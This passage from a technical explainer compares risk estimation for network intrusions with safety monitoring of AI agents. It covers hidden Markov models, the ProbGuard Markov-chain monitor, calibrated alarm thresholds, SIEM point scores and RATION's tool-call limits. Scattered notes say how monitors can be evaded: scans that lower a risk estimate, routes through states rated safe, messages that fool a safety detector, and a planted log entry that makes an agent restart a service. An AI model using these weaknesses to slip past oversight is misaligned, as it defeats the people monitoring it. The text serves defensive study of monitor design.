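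The network's total risk was less informative than the curves for individual machines. The break-ins and the search for the vulnerable program produced clear peaks, but the first scan and the installation of the software hardly stood out. With 1,016 machines at 1.09 each, the total never settles below 1,107, and one machine at maximum risk adds only about 9% to that. Most of this background comes from the small probabilities that each machine is being probed or attacked.

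Årnes and colleagues also counted how many alerts received a high priority, leaving out those from the flood (93% of the total) and from one router (another 6%). Of the rest, 52% had a priority below 20 and 10% had one of 80 or more, which they regard as successful prioritisation. But the flood's alerts all had the highest priority, and the router's would have had it too, so about 99% of all alerts would have been at the top of an administrator's list. That priority was right for the flood but probably wrong for the router's 2,000 or so alerts, and Årnes and colleagues suggest giving routers different tables. A low share of urgent alerts also doesn't show that the right ones were urgent, and the paper doesn't report how many of the alerts that should have been urgent were.

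### Three days of ordinary traffic

The second test used the same tables on three days of real traffic from part of the Technical University of Vienna's network, with no known security incidents. Most of the time, the total stayed near its minimum of about 277 (254 machines at 1.09 each).

The risk rose during two periods because of alerts about outgoing traffic. One machine reached the maximum risk several times, but the underlying traffic showed that one user's habits had set off false alerts. False alerts can raise the risk this much because the model treats each alert as separate evidence, even if a single harmless program causes them all. In the published tables, an alert about outgoing traffic is only 2.5 times as likely on a compromised machine as on a good one, but about fifteen of them in consecutive seconds push the risk to around 90.

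A web server showed a more useful pattern, with its risk rising to between 20 and 40 at regular intervals because outsiders really were probing it. Over the three days, 2.5% of alerts had a priority of 80 or more. There were no known incidents, so any of these alerts that warned of a break-in were presumably false.

The calculation was fast. The program processed the three days of data in just under 21 minutes and the Lincoln Laboratory data in less than three. The Lincoln Laboratory data required about 12 million updates, so each took roughly 14 microseconds. The time per update depends on the number of states and doesn't grow with the number of earlier alerts. Both tests used recorded data, so these times don't include how long detectors take to produce and deliver an alert.

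### Quiet intruders

In the Lincoln Laboratory test, the risk of the machine called Mill peaked at the break-in and again about 17 minutes later, when the attacker installed the flooding software. It fell in between, although the attacker could return at any time. As in the two-state example, the risk fell because no alerts arrived. The transition table doesn't cause the fall, since it makes recovery from a compromise practically impossible.

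On a machine without its own detector, a second without alerts has a probability of 0.84 if the machine is compromised and about 0.91 if it is good. The model applies this difference every second, so a minute without alerts divides the odds of compromise by about 120. But all sixty quiet seconds may have a single cause, such as an intruder who has installed a program and disconnected. The model still counts them as sixty separate pieces of evidence, just as it counts one program's false alerts fifteen times.

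The model relies heavily on the absence of alerts as evidence that a machine is not compromised. Its transition table gives each machine a 0.000005 chance of being compromised in any second, or about 35% per day. Over the three days in Vienna, that alone would imply about 184 compromised machines out of 254. But the absence of alerts lowers the estimate so much that a quiet machine has only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of being compromised. If an intruder never triggers an alert, the machine's risk stays at 1.09, the same as an untouched machine's.

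An intruder can also lower the estimated risk on purpose. Årnes and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the model could hide a successful break-in by triggering less serious alerts afterwards. Suppose three alerts have raised the probability of compromise to 79%. If the attacker then scans the same machine from outside and triggers five scan alerts in five seconds, the probability falls to about 2%, because scans are more typical of a machine that somebody is probing or attacking than of one they already control.

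Årnes and colleagues wanted a machine's risk figure to fall after an incident, because otherwise more and more machines would end up at the maximum. They describe the figure as a level of "risk activity". A figure that falls this way is reasonable for deciding which alert to open first, but an expected loss should stay high for as long as the intruder has access.

As an alternative, they propose a model in which a machine can only move to more serious states, and they say the probability of compromise then never decreases. The prediction step never lowers the probability, but the correction step can. In the two-state example, which has this structure, the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.57. A defender who wants the warning to last could keep it active until somebody has inspected the machine, then enter the result as a new and much more reliable observation.

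### Alerts that arrive irregularly

Updating once per second works badly when alerts arrive in bursts. The 2006 program processes one alert per machine per second, queues others for up to a minute and discards any that would wait longer, so the risk figure can be a minute out of date during a burst. Shorter steps would help but would need a new transition table, because a 1% chance per second is very different from a 1% chance per tenth of a second.

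Haslum and Årnes (2007), in *Multisensor Real-Time Risk Assessment Using Continuous-Time Hidden Markov Models*, extended the method to continuous time. Such a model replaces transition probabilities with rates, such as 0.01 compromises per minute, and calculates the transition table for whatever gap separates two observations. If the matrix A contains the rates and the gap is Δ, that table is the matrix exponential:

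T(Δ) = exp(A × Δ)

With two states and no recovery, a machine that is safe at the start of a gap of length Δ has a probability of 1 − e^(−aΔ) of being compromised by the end, where a is the rate of compromise. If each step in the worked example lasts a minute, this probability is 1% after one minute, 9.6% after ten and 45% after an hour. The correction step stays the same.

The formula requires constant rates, which suit security poorly when attackers become more active at night or after someone publishes a new flaw. *Beyond time-homogeneity for continuous-time multistate Markov models* (2022) aims to remove this restriction.

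A designer also has to decide how the model treats gaps between alerts. Suppose two alerts have raised the risk in the worked example to 75, and ten quiet minutes follow. If the model applies only the prediction step during the gap, the risk rises to 78, because the machine has had ten more minutes to be compromised. If the model counts every quiet minute as evidence, the risk falls to 0.8. A continuous-time model can include this evidence by giving each state its own alert rate. If the diagonal matrix M contains those rates, exp[(A − M) × Δ] combines the possible changes of state with the probability of receiving no alerts.

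Counting a lack of alerts as evidence that a machine is safe makes sense if a compromised machine usually triggers alerts, but not if the detector may have stopped working.

The continuous-time approach is still used to detect attacks on physical systems under computer control, as in *Probabilistic state estimation for labeled continuous time Markov models* (Lefebvre, Seatzu and colleagues, 2022).

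### Combining several detectors

Haslum and Årnes also weight the input from several sensors, since a machine may have one reliable detector and one poor one. Haslum's 2010 thesis, *Real-Time Network Intrusion Prevention*, compares three ways to combine them:

- Average the risk estimates from the separate sensors. If a reliable sensor gives 80 and a poor one gives 0, the average is 40, which is worse than using the reliable sensor alone.
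- Give more weight to the estimates with less variance. This produces the most precise weighted average, but only if the sensors' errors are independent.
- Keep one set of state probabilities for the machine, and update it after each alert with the observation table of the sensor that sent it.

The third method suits alerts that arrive at different times. It automatically gives a poor sensor less influence, because that sensor's alerts are almost as likely on a safe machine as on a compromised one. But the method still overstates the evidence when two sensors respond to the same harmless event, such as the nightly backup described earlier.

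### Machines that affect each other

The 2006 model calculates each machine's risk separately, then adds the risks up. Adding them is correct, because expected losses add up even when the events depend on each other. However, a break-in on the web server doesn't change the estimate for the database behind it, whereas it would in a Bayesian attack graph. The probability calculated for the database therefore leaves out relevant evidence. Årnes and colleagues recognise this limitation and leave connections between machines to future work.

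### Learning the tables from data

Årnes and colleagues acknowledge that setting the tables by hand takes time and gives uncertain results. Much depends on judgement, as their two example networks show. For a university, they choose a 1% chance per step that a good machine becomes compromised, and detectors that report the correct state 70% of the time. For a military network, they choose 0.1% and 97%.

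The standard way to learn the tables is the Baum-Welch algorithm, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the tables to make the recorded observations more probable. It doesn't need anyone to label which machines were compromised. But it can settle on tables that no small change would improve, even though a very different set would be better. The bachelor's thesis *Intrusion Detection in IT Infrastructures using Hidden Markov Models* suggests this is why models trained without labels gave inconsistent results when identifying the stages of an attack. Models trained with labels scored higher on average and were more consistent. Labels also fix the meaning of the states. Without them, a two-state model might learn to distinguish day from night, since traffic and alerts change with office hours.

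Mirzaei and colleagues report that other researchers have used a genetic algorithm to tune the tables. This method still has to score each set of tables, which requires some record of what really happened.

A testbed can supply that record. For *IT Intrusion Detection Using Statistical Learning and Testbed Measurements* (2024), researchers attacked an emulated company infrastructure and trained several models on the measurements. The hidden Markov model was effective at predicting when an attack started, what type it was and which actions the attacker took. An LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network for sequences, was more accurate with enough training data, but the hidden Markov model needed less data and computing power. Both did better when they also received data from Snort.

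This supports the method better than the hand-set 2006 demonstrations do, but it tests how well the method predicts attacks, not the risk figure, which also requires costs. The researchers choose how often attacks happen, as in a simulation, so an organisation would have to take that rate from its own records. The observation table may transfer better if the organisation's detectors and ordinary traffic are similar to those in the test.

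## Markov chains for AI agents: ProbGuard

A hidden Markov model is useful for networks because nobody can directly see whether an intruder controls a machine. An AI agent's situation is often easier to observe. Software can check which files an agent has opened, or whether a household robot has left the stove on, so an ordinary Markov chain may be enough. Wang and Sun (2025) use such a chain in *Pro2Guard* to forecast, at every step, whether an agent will complete the rest of its task safely. They later renamed the system ProbGuard.

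The risk figures in the previous section estimate whether a break-in has already happened. ProbGuard estimates future risk, so in principle it can trigger a response before any harm occurs.

### Turning recorded runs into a forecast

ProbGuard starts from a list of predicates, usually chosen by experts, which are true-or-false statements about the agent and its surroundings. In one of Wang and Sun's examples, a household agent must never leave the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on. This rule needs three predicates, which are that the stove is on, that the agent is in the kitchen, and that the time limit has passed. Each combination of true and false values is a state, so three predicates give at most eight states. This simplification, known as predicate abstraction, ignores everything else, including what is on the stove.

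The designers then record runs of the agent and convert each run into a sequence of states. They calculate the chain's transition probabilities by counting how often one state follows another. In another of Wang and Sun's examples, where the hazard is a fork inside a running microwave, one transition has a probability of 31 ÷ 184, or about 17%.

A dangerous step may be possible even if it never appears in the recordings. ProbGuard therefore adds a small constant to the count of every transition that makes physical sense, a technique called Laplace smoothing. Suppose the recordings contain 20 transitions out of a state, three next states are possible, and the constant is 1. A step that never occurred then gets a probability of 1 ÷ 23, or about 4%. With only 5 recorded transitions, it would get 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%. When data are scarce, the constant therefore largely determines the risk.

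While the agent works, ProbGuard identifies its current state and looks ahead. The probability of staying safe from state i is an average over the possible next states:

safe(i) = Σⱼ T(i, j) × safe(j)

T is the transition table, as in the previous section. The hazardous state has value 0 and a finished task has value 1.

Suppose an agent in the kitchen with the stove on finishes the task with probability 0.8 and walks out with probability 0.2. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.75 and stays away too long with probability 0.25. Call the probability of staying safe k in the kitchen and a when the agent is away:

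k = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × a

a = 0.75 × k + 0.25 × 0

The solution is k ≈ 0.94 and a ≈ 0.71. The two equations account for all paths, no matter how many times the agent goes back and forth. A Bayesian network could not contain this cycle.

ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would let this agent turn on the stove but intervene when the agent left the kitchen. It can stop the agent, ask the user, or re-prompt the language model with an explanation of the danger. In Wang and Sun's microwave example, the probability of staying safe starts at 0.96 and falls to 0.66 once the fork is in the microwave. With a threshold of 0.95, ProbGuard intervenes at that point, two steps before the hazard, even though the agent would probably have stayed safe.

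A threshold of 0.9 allows a 10% risk however much the accident would cost. If an interruption costs $5 and prevents the accident, it is worthwhile once the risk of ruining a $100 pan reaches 5%, or once the risk of a $200,000 fire reaches 0.0025%. A single threshold would therefore be far too strict for the pan or far too lax for the fire.

### Warning times in simulated driving

Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard on simulated driving and on household tasks. The driving tests used Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo's planner is not a language model, so these tests evaluate the forecasting method but not how well it works on AI agents.

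The researchers learned a chain from 30 recorded runs of each of seven traffic scenarios that lead to a collision or a breach of traffic law. They measured the warning time between the first alert and the violation. The first version of the paper sets its thresholds on the probability of a violation, and the later version sets them on the probability of staying safe. The table gives the first version's warning times in seconds, with the thresholds converted to the later convention, and the later version's false-alarm rates.

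| Scenario | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: traffic law 38 | No warning | 1.00 | 15.84 |
| 2: traffic law 51 | No warning | 0.01 | 15.16 |
| 3: collision | 0.35 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| 4: traffic law 51 | No warning | 6.04 | 21.07 |
| 5: traffic law 51 | No warning | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| 6: collision | No warning | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| 7: traffic law 53 | No warning | 0.77 | 0.77 |
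| False-alarm rate on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

ProbGuard's headline result is that it predicted every violation, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. It did so at a threshold of 0.7, where it also flagged every safe run, so its warnings did not distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones.

At a threshold of 0.5, ProbGuard still predicted all seven violations, but it flagged 75% of safe runs. By Bayes' rule, if one run in ten ended in a violation, an alert would raise the probability of a violation from 10% to only 13%. Wang and Sun recommend 0.3 as a practical threshold because it caused no false alarms. At that threshold, however, the table shows a warning in only one scenario, 0.35 seconds before the collision.

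Scenario 3, a difficult left turn, helps explain the long warnings. In the chain, a barely moving car with nothing in its way has a 47% chance of a collision, compared with 42% if it is moving faster and 57% if another vehicle with priority is ahead. The probability of staying safe is below 0.7 in all three cases, so the alert starts while the road is still clear.

These probabilities also depend on the choice of scenarios. A car that stops before a left turn might face a 47% chance of a crash in a simulation built to produce crashes, but a chain learned from that simulation would overstate the risk on an ordinary road. The base rate matters here as much as it does for intrusion alerts.

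Each check took about 101 milliseconds. Wang and Sun suggest running one every 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, which they consider fast enough. That is fast enough for a warning of several seconds, but checks half a second apart could miss the 0.35-second warning, and the 0.01-second warning in scenario 2 would end before a check finished.

### Safety and task completion in the household

The household tests did use an AI agent, running on the language model GPT-4o-mini. It worked in a simulated home on tasks that could lead to hazards, such as putting metal in a microwave. Wang and Sun again recorded 30 runs per task to learn the chain. They then compared halting the agent with re-prompting it:

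| Response and threshold | Runs with an unsafe outcome | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt, 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt, 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt, 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt, 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt, 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Halting at the strictest threshold cut unsafe outcomes by 93.60%, but the agent completed only about a sixth as many tasks as it did without a monitor. Re-prompting at the same threshold cut unsafe outcomes by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the completed tasks. Re-prompting at this threshold was also better on both measures than halting at a threshold of 0.5. Halting ends the task, while an agent that gets a warning can fix the problem, for example by taking a fork out of the microwave, and continue.

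The first version of the paper also compares ProbGuard with AgentSpec, an earlier system from the same group that checks each action against hand-written rules. AgentSpec cut unsafe outcomes to 19.79% without reducing task completion, so it did better on both measures than halting at 0.3 or 0.5. ProbGuard's re-prompting prevented more unsafe outcomes than AgentSpec, but the agent completed about 12 fewer tasks in every hundred.

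Which option is best depends on the cost of an unsafe outcome relative to the value of a completed task. Multiplying the percentages by these values gives an expected benefit for each option:

| Cost of an unsafe outcome, if a completed task is worth 1 | Best option |
|---|---|
| Less than 2.0 | AgentSpec |
| 2.0 to 3.1 | Re-prompt, 0.9 |
| 3.1 to 3.8 | Halt, 0.7 |
| 3.8 to 4.0 | Halt, 0.9 |
| More than 4.0 | Don't use the agent for these tasks |

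On these figures, strict halting is best only in a narrow range, although it sounds like the right choice for serious hazards. A kitchen fire does far more than four times as much harm as a hot meal does good, so a 2.60% chance of an unsafe outcome is too high when the agent completes only one task in ten. The calculation applies only to tasks as hazardous as these, since an agent that mostly dusts shelves would have far fewer accidents to prevent.

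ProbGuard's calculation initially took 430 milliseconds per decision. Because the chain doesn't change, ProbGuard can calculate the probability for every state in advance and then look it up. That reduced the delay to 5–8 milliseconds for small chains and less than 50 milliseconds for chains with 32 states, which is short compared with the time a language model takes to choose its next action. ProbGuard also used 12.05% fewer tokens than AgentSpec on average, because it predicts trouble earlier.

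### What the chain leaves out

ProbGuard can predict only the violations that its predicates describe. If experts define the microwave hazard as a fork inside a running microwave, an agent that heats a metal spoon never enters the hazardous state, and ProbGuard's estimate of its probability of staying safe remains high. A broader predicate about metal objects would cover the spoon, but not a sealed jar that might explode. The attack graph with no rule for leaks through web searches had the same weakness.

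The abstraction also discards history, so two agents in the same state get the same forecast however they got there. For example, an email agent about to message an outside address poses a much higher risk if it has just read a confidential contract, but a chain without a predicate for this gives the same forecast either way.

Designers can restore some of the history by making it part of the state. The time limit in the stove example does this, and so would a predicate for "has read a confidential file". For some traffic laws, Wang and Sun add a predicate that records whether the car broke the law at any point in the last 100 time frames. But each new predicate can double the number of states, which leaves less data for each state from the same recordings. Five predicates allow 32 states and ten allow 1,024, and 30 recorded runs might never visit most of those 1,024.

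Wang and Sun offer a formal guarantee of accuracy, but their experiments used too few runs for it to apply. The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. This requires 185 to 1,016 recorded runs for the driving scenarios and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks, but they used 30 in each case. They acknowledge this and argue that the monitor works in practice with fewer runs. Even with enough runs, an estimate close to the threshold could fall on the wrong side of it. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, an estimate of 0.86 would trigger an alert although the true probability might be 0.96.

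Driving needs so many runs because the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time, and the outcome depends on very rare transitions. Suppose a car's estimated chance of crashing in each time step is 1 in 100,000, and its chance of reaching its destination is the same. The forecast will be a crash on half its trips. If the true chance of crashing is 2 in 100,000, it will crash on two thirds of them. A tiny error in the probability of one transition therefore has a large effect on the forecast.

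Smoothing makes this worse, because the added constant can be large compared with such small probabilities. With smoothing, the guarantee would need an impractical number of driving runs, so Wang and Sun didn't use smoothing in the driving tests. As a result, any transition missing from the recordings gets a probability of zero, even though an event that doesn't occur in 30 runs could still happen in nearly one run in ten.

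The guarantee also covers only errors in the estimated probabilities. As Wang and Sun point out, it doesn't cover errors caused by badly chosen predicates, so more data would not help with the spoon or the confidential contract.

Wang and Sun did not test ProbGuard on agents that handle email, calendars and bank accounts, because benchmarks for such agents involve less randomness, which they think makes violations easier to predict. But deliberate attacks pose a different problem. If the recordings contain no prompt injections, the chain has no basis for estimating how an injected agent behaves. If the designers add some, the forecast depends on how many they add, and an attacker who learns the predicates can look for a harmful route through states that the chain rates as safe.

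### When the underlying model changes

The chain describes how a particular agent behaved before deployment. If the agent's owner replaces GPT-4o-mini with another language model, the predicates still make sense, but the transition probabilities may be wrong.

Suppose the new model in the stove example leaves the kitchen with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2. The true probability of staying safe when the stove is on would fall from 0.94 to 0.73. ProbGuard would still calculate 0.94 from the old chain and not intervene until the agent left the room. A more careful model could instead trigger unnecessary alerts because the chain is based on the old model's behavior. A new system prompt or a new tool could have similar effects.

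A large change would be fairly easy to detect by continuing to count transitions. If the old chain predicts that the agent will leave the kitchen 4 times out of 20 and the agent leaves 12 times, the probability of a difference at least that large by chance is about 1 in 10,000. Small changes would take many more observations to detect. Wang and Sun leave online updates to future work. Banerjee and Raju's CENTRY framework would update its model continually, but it has not had a comparable test.

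Another problem with updating from live runs is that ProbGuard's own interventions affect the data. If ProbGuard always calls the agent back to the kitchen in time, leaving the stove on will never lead to a hazard in the new recordings. A chain trained on them would give a higher estimate of safety, so ProbGuard would stop intervening and the hazard would return. The designers would need to exclude runs with interventions, or record new runs in a simulator with the monitor switched off. Either way, every change of model requires new data, and collecting it would probably take far longer than recalculating the chain.

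### Alarm rules with a false-alarm guarantee

ProbGuard's operator chooses its threshold, and the driving tests show that a plausible value can perform badly. Statistical methods can instead set a threshold so that the monitor flags no more than a chosen share of safe runs.

This share has to apply to the whole run, not to each check. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) shows that a calibrated score isn't enough. Calibration means, for example, that 90% of the steps with a score of 0.9 belong to successful runs. It doesn't determine how many successful runs will fall below the threshold at some point. On one set of questions, a rule that was supposed to flag at most 40% of successful runs flagged 60% of them.

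Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, test a simple solution. They collect runs that somebody has labelled as safe or unsafe, look at the lowest safety score in each safe run, and set the threshold so that few of those scores fall below it. If k of n safe runs would trigger an alarm, the rule for a false-alarm rate of at most ε is:

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε

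With 199 safe runs and a limit of 5%, k can be at most 9. The limit then holds on average over the possible sets of labelled runs. A stricter version makes the limit hold for all but a small, chosen share of those sets, but it usually catches fewer unsafe runs.

Sadhuka and colleagues use the whole sequence of scores instead of the lowest one. Their monitor estimates how many times more likely the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one, and raises an alarm when this ratio gets too high. If the ratio were exact, a threshold of 20 would flag at most one successful run in 20, however often the monitor checked. Because it is an estimate, they set the threshold from labelled runs. Limiting false alarms to 5% of successful runs with 95% confidence takes at least 59 labelled successful runs, and a 1% limit at the same confidence takes 299. With fewer, the method sets an infinite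 threshold and never raises an alarm.

In Schirmer and colleagues' test on mathematics problems, the simple threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while the ratio method flagged somewhat more of them but much later. The earlier alarm may be more useful for a monitor that is supposed to prevent harm.

A false-alarm guarantee doesn't ensure that a monitor detects anything. Schirmer and colleagues' monitors caught nearly all the harmful replies in a dataset for which they had a specially trained detector, but fewer than 80% of the successful attempts in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies. Token probabilities were a weak signal, as they were in the insurance workflow. With a false-alarm limit of 30%, they caught about half of the wrong mathematics solutions, while a separate checking model caught over 90%. In ProbGuard's driving tests, a 5% false-alarm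 limit would require a threshold below 0.5, probably close to 0.3, and the monitor missed six of the seven violations at 0.3.

The limit doesn't remove the base-rate problem either. If 10 of 10,000 sessions are malicious, a 5% limit still allows about 500 false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues' method can limit the share of missed detections instead, but this needs labelled unsafe runs and doesn't control false alarms.

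Both methods assume that the labelled runs resemble live runs. A change of language model can break this assumption, just as it can make ProbGuard's chain wrong. An attacker can also break it by writing messages that the safety detector rates highly. Both methods were mainly tested on answers and conversations with known labels, and Sadhuka and colleagues leave detecting harmful agent runs to future work.

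In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced another kind of alarm for such changes. It tracks a model's average loss, such as its error rate, over time and ignores changes in the data that don't make the results worse. The method needs true labels, which usually take human effort to produce. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), Zhang, Cai and colleagues reduce the number of human labels needed by having another model label most cases and using a few human labels to correct its mistakes.

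Suppose the labelling model estimates an error rate of 12% on the unchecked cases. On the cases that people also checked, it estimates 10%, but the true rate is 14%. Adding this 4-point difference to 12% gives a corrected estimate of 16%. An alarm sounds when a cautious lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds a cautious upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance.

This guarantee holds regardless of how the data change or how good the labelling model is, but it requires some true labels at every step, independent samples, and a loss with a known maximum. Successive tool calls in one session are not independent, so for an agent the natural sample would be a whole session.

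The method is slow to raise an alarm. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a language model that answered exam-style questions, with one human-labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones per step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500, or step 530 with human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, it came at about step 450. Between steps 280 and 500, the model would have answered about 3,520 questions.

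Some of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment. Suppose the limit is 10%, and an agent fails in 5% of sessions for 1,000 steps, then in 20%. The average doesn't reach the limit until 500 steps after the change, even if every failure is known immediately. Restarting the average whenever the owner installs a new model would help with planned changes, but not with changes nobody has noticed.

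Such an alarm would come much too late to stop an agent from leaving the stove on, but it could show that the agent has become less safe and that its chain needs new data. Banerjee and Raju note that it would not identify the cause.

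## Cumulative risk scores: security alerts and AI agents' tool calls

The monitors in the previous section need recorded or labelled runs to estimate risk. Security teams often use a simpler method. Each suspicious event adds points to a total for a user or machine, and someone investigates when the total gets too high. Researchers have recently tried keeping such totals for AI agents too.

### Too many alerts to read

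A security operations centre is the team that reviews an organisation's alerts. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts from one such centre over four years. That is about 79,000 a day, more than any team could open.

An alert may come from a real attack, an attempted one, or harmless activity that set off the detector. The nightly backup described earlier is harmless. The detector correctly detects that a program copied thousands of files, but nobody is stealing them. Recognising this requires knowing the backup schedule, which better detection of copying wouldn't provide. The alert also recurs every night, which is a problem for any method that adds up alerts.

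Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, studied how analysts in these centres see their tools' alarms. The study is qualitative, so the 99% in its title should not be read as a measurement. Even a true figure of 99% would not prove that the detectors were bad, because of the base-rate problem. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that tools should produce alarms that analysts can interpret and act on promptly, to reduce "alarm burnout" and improve decisions.

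Analysts also find it hard to explain their own judgements. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees told true alarms from false ones in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. An analyst learns even less from a total of 120 points than from the alerts behind it, so a scoring system needs to show those alerts too.

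### Three alerts and one threshold

Splunk Enterprise Security is a widely used SIEM, the kind of central log described earlier. Its makers call their scoring method risk-based alerting. Each detection rule carries a number of points, which administrators can change. When the rule fires, the points go to the user or machine involved. As Splunk describes it, the system adds up these points and raises an alert for the analysts when the sum reaches a threshold:

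total = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are the points from every event in the time window. One of the default rules uses a threshold of 100 points and a window of 24 hours. Suppose an intruder has taken over an accountant's account, and the administrators have assigned these points:

| Time | Event | Points | Total over the past 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | Login from an unfamiliar country | 30 | 30 |
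| Monday, 14:00 | New remote-control program on the laptop | 40 | 70 |
| Monday, 20:00 | Large upload to an outside site | 50 | 120 |

None of these events would reach the threshold alone, but together they do, and the analyst gets one case instead of three. If the intruder waits until 10:00 on Tuesday to upload the files, the login has dropped out of the window and the total is only 90.

Two other default alerts make waiting less effective. According to Splunk, one triggers when events on a single machine come from three data sources within three days. The other triggers when several attacker tactics appear within seven days, as categorized in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. If the login system, the laptop and the firewall each reported one of the accountant's events, and these were all linked to the laptop, the three-day alert would still catch the delayed upload.

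A longer window catches slower intruders but also collects more false alarms. Elastic's *Entity risk scoring* feature scores users, machines and services based on the past 30 days. Suppose a harmless employee causes one 20-point false alert every two days. A plain sum of those points never exceeds 20 over 24 hours but reaches 300 over 30 days, so a threshold of 100 would wrongly flag the employee only with the longer window.

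Splunk, describing its own product, says its method gives analysts a "high-fidelity security story" by correlating events. Grouping alerts and setting a threshold will nearly always leave fewer cases to open, but those cases may not include the real attacks. A test would have to count missed attacks as well as analysts' hours to show that scoring saves work safely.

### When one rule keeps firing

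Suppose the rule that detects bulk copying adds only 10 points but fires once per folder. A backup of 11 folders gives the server 110 points, enough to pass the threshold. A backup of 50 folders gives it 500, so a list sorted by total would put the server far above the accountant's account. The 50 alerts have one cause, but the sum counts each one as a separate reason for suspicion. The hidden Markov model in Vienna had the same problem when one user's habits set off a series of alerts.

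Administrators can raise the threshold, and Splunk gives 200 as an example. That would prevent the alert for the 11-folder backup, but also the one for the accountant's 120 points. Alerts based on variety work better here, because 50 alerts from one rule still come from one data source. They would raise a false alarm if the backup also triggered the firewall and the antivirus software.

Another solution is to give repeated alerts less weight. For example, a program could sort the alerts by points, count the highest in full, and halve the weight of each one after it. The accountant's total becomes 50 + 20 + 7.5 = 77.5. The backup server's becomes 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which stays below 20 however many folders there are. If no rule is worth more than 100 points, the total can't exceed 200, and halving it gives a score between 0 and 100. The accountant scores 39 and the server less than 10.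 The drawback is that repetition is sometimes evidence of an attack. A thousand failed logins suggest that somebody is guessing passwords, but this formula would give them less than twice the score of a single failed login.

Splunk also has a newer score, from 0 to 100, that is a weighted average of several components over the past seven days. By default, Splunk recalculates it every 20 minutes rather than after each event. Waiting up to 20 minutes for a new score could delay the response from 26 minutes to 45, too late to stop the earlier intruder, who needed 40 minutes.

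### When a sum of points is a probability

A common objection to these scores is that a sum of points is not a probability. It can be one in disguise, however, if the points measure the strength of the evidence on a logarithmic scale:

points = 10 × log₁₀[P(alert | malicious) ÷ P(alert | harmless)]

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so adding such points is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule after each alert. In the base-rate example, the starting odds correspond to −30 points, and each alert multiplies the odds by 95, which adds 19.8 points. One alert raises the total to −10.2 points, a probability of 8.7%, and a second independent alert raises it to 9.6 points, a probability of 90%, as before.

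The plain sum differs from this calculation in several ways:

- It starts at zero for everyone, whether one account in ten is compromised or one in a million.
- Administrators choose the points by judgement, so an alert worth 40 need not be stronger evidence than one worth 20.
- Points only leave the total when they pass out of the time window. The absence of further alerts never counts as evidence that an account is safe.
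- It treats all alerts as independent, although the backup's alerts are not.

A team can still give its totals a meaning by recording what investigators find. If 60 accounts passed 100 points last year and investigators found that 3 of them were compromised, an account that passes the threshold has roughly a 5% chance of being compromised. The estimate is rough with so few cases, and it needs revising whenever somebody changes the points or adds a rule. It also doesn't apply to other companies. Splunk warns that its range of scores is not an industry standard and advises comparing machines that have similar roles and priority.

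### RATION: limits on an agent's whole task

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses running totals to control AI agents. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work at the AI company Perplexity. The paper points out that an agent can cause harm through steps that are each permitted. For example, an attacker could plant a log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart may be permitted, but together they keep the service offline.

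Before each task, a language model reads the user's request and extracts any limits the user stated. It also assigns the request to a category, such as scheduling or payments, which determines the limits based on past runs:

| Source | Rule | Example | If a call breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Permitted values | Send email only to one address | Block |
| User's request | Limit on one call | At most $200 per transfer | Block |
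| User's request | Limit on the whole task | At most three emails | Block |
| Past runs | List of permitted tools | Calendar tools for scheduling | Block |
| Past runs | Limits on tool calls, on write and execute calls, and on tokens | 17,000 tokens | Hold, and ask the agent to reconsider |

Write and execute calls are those that change data or contact an outside party. During the task, an ordinary program checks every call against these rules without further judgement from a language model, so updating the totals takes very little computation. In one group of tests, the defended agent used about a third more tokens overall than an undefended one.

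The limits in the last row come from harmless past runs in the same category. By default, each limit is the 95th percentile. For example, if 95 of 100 past runs used at most 10 write and execute calls, the limit is 10. About 5% of future harmless runs should exceed each limit if they resemble the past ones. Because RATION limits three quantities, it may interrupt up to 15% of harmless runs. With fewer than 20 past runs, each limit is the highest value seen. With nine past runs, a new harmless run has up to a 10% chance of exceeding each limit.

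RATION doesn't add the three quantities into one score, so users don't have to decide how many tokens are as risky as an email. A percentile is also easier to interpret than a sum of points, but it isn't the probability of an attack. Suppose one run in 1,000 is under attack, and 60% of attacked runs exceed a limit that 5% of harmless runs also exceed. By Bayes' rule, a run that exceeds the limit has a 1.2% chance of being under attack.

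### What a persistent agent gets

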